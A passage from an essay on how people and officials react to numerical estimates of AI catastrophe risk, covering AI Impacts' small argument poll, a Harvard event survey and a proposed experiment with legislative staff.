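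Other studies measured support for regulation without presenting people with different probabilities of catastrophe. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about AI raised perceived risk the most, while a hopeful one raised support for regulation the most. If that result holds up, the most alarming warning does not necessarily win the most support for a law. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of public preferences on regulation, asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from "always an opportunity" to "always a risk". Answers on that scale do not show whether people would respond differently to a 1 per cent and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe.

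The closest thing to a test of how an expert's number affects people is an informal poll of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts, the group behind the researcher survey. In *what happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, participants gave a p(doom) before and after reading one of 11 arguments. In the main round, with about 500 people, the average starting answer was 24 per cent and the median was 11. After reading, 65 per cent gave the same answer, 20 per cent gave a higher one and 15 per cent gave a lower one. On average, answers rose by only about 1.3 percentage points.

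The appeal to expert opinion was the least effective argument at raising estimates, behind even a control argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. A likely reason, pointed out in a reader's comment on the AI Impacts blog, is that the appeal said experts put "substantial credence (e.g. 5%)" on human extinction. Most participants had started above 5 per cent, so a figure that campaigners use to raise concern may have given them a reason to worry less.

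The poll is weak evidence. Only about 45 people saw each argument in the main round, and AI Impacts calls the poll "small and scrappy". Small changes to the format also had large effects. In an early version that printed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their p(doom) and seven raised it. People who chose from buttons showing ranges, including "less than 1%", started with lower estimates than people who typed a number or moved a slider.

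Attending a live event may change minds more. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median estimate among 89 people at Harvard rose from 50 to 70 per cent. But they had chosen to attend, and no comparison group attended a different event, so some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted.

### From a questionnaire to a law

Almost everyone in these studies considered a number on their own, once and within minutes. An official usually has colleagues to consult, a budget to defend and interest groups to answer, and can send an estimate back for more work. An experiment in which one person reads one figure can't reproduce what happened in Kansas, where reviewers told decision-makers not to trust the laboratory's 0.11 per cent, or in Britain, where officials used a table of discount factors without having to see the allowance for catastrophe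 built into it.

Most of the risks people had to act on were also moderate. The main probabilities in the hostage raid ranged from 50 to 80 per cent, and Mr Jones's risk was 20 per cent. Nobody has shown that officials treat a 0.4 per cent chance of extinction as cautiously as a 65 per cent chance of finding hostages, and the large effect of answering in odds is a reason to doubt that they do.

A more useful experiment would give legislative staff the same warning about AI, but vary whether it described the risk as "remote", "5 per cent" or "1 in 20", and randomly attribute it to a named scientist, a survey or nobody. Researchers could then ask staff which bills they would support and what further evidence they would request. The reaction to Hubinger's figure in September 2026 can't isolate the effect of the number, because it reached Congress together with its source and the recent break-in.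 Climate researchers are closer to such a test. Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren (2025, *Climate Doom and Policy Support*) have registered an information experiment with a representative American sample, which is due to end in January 2027.
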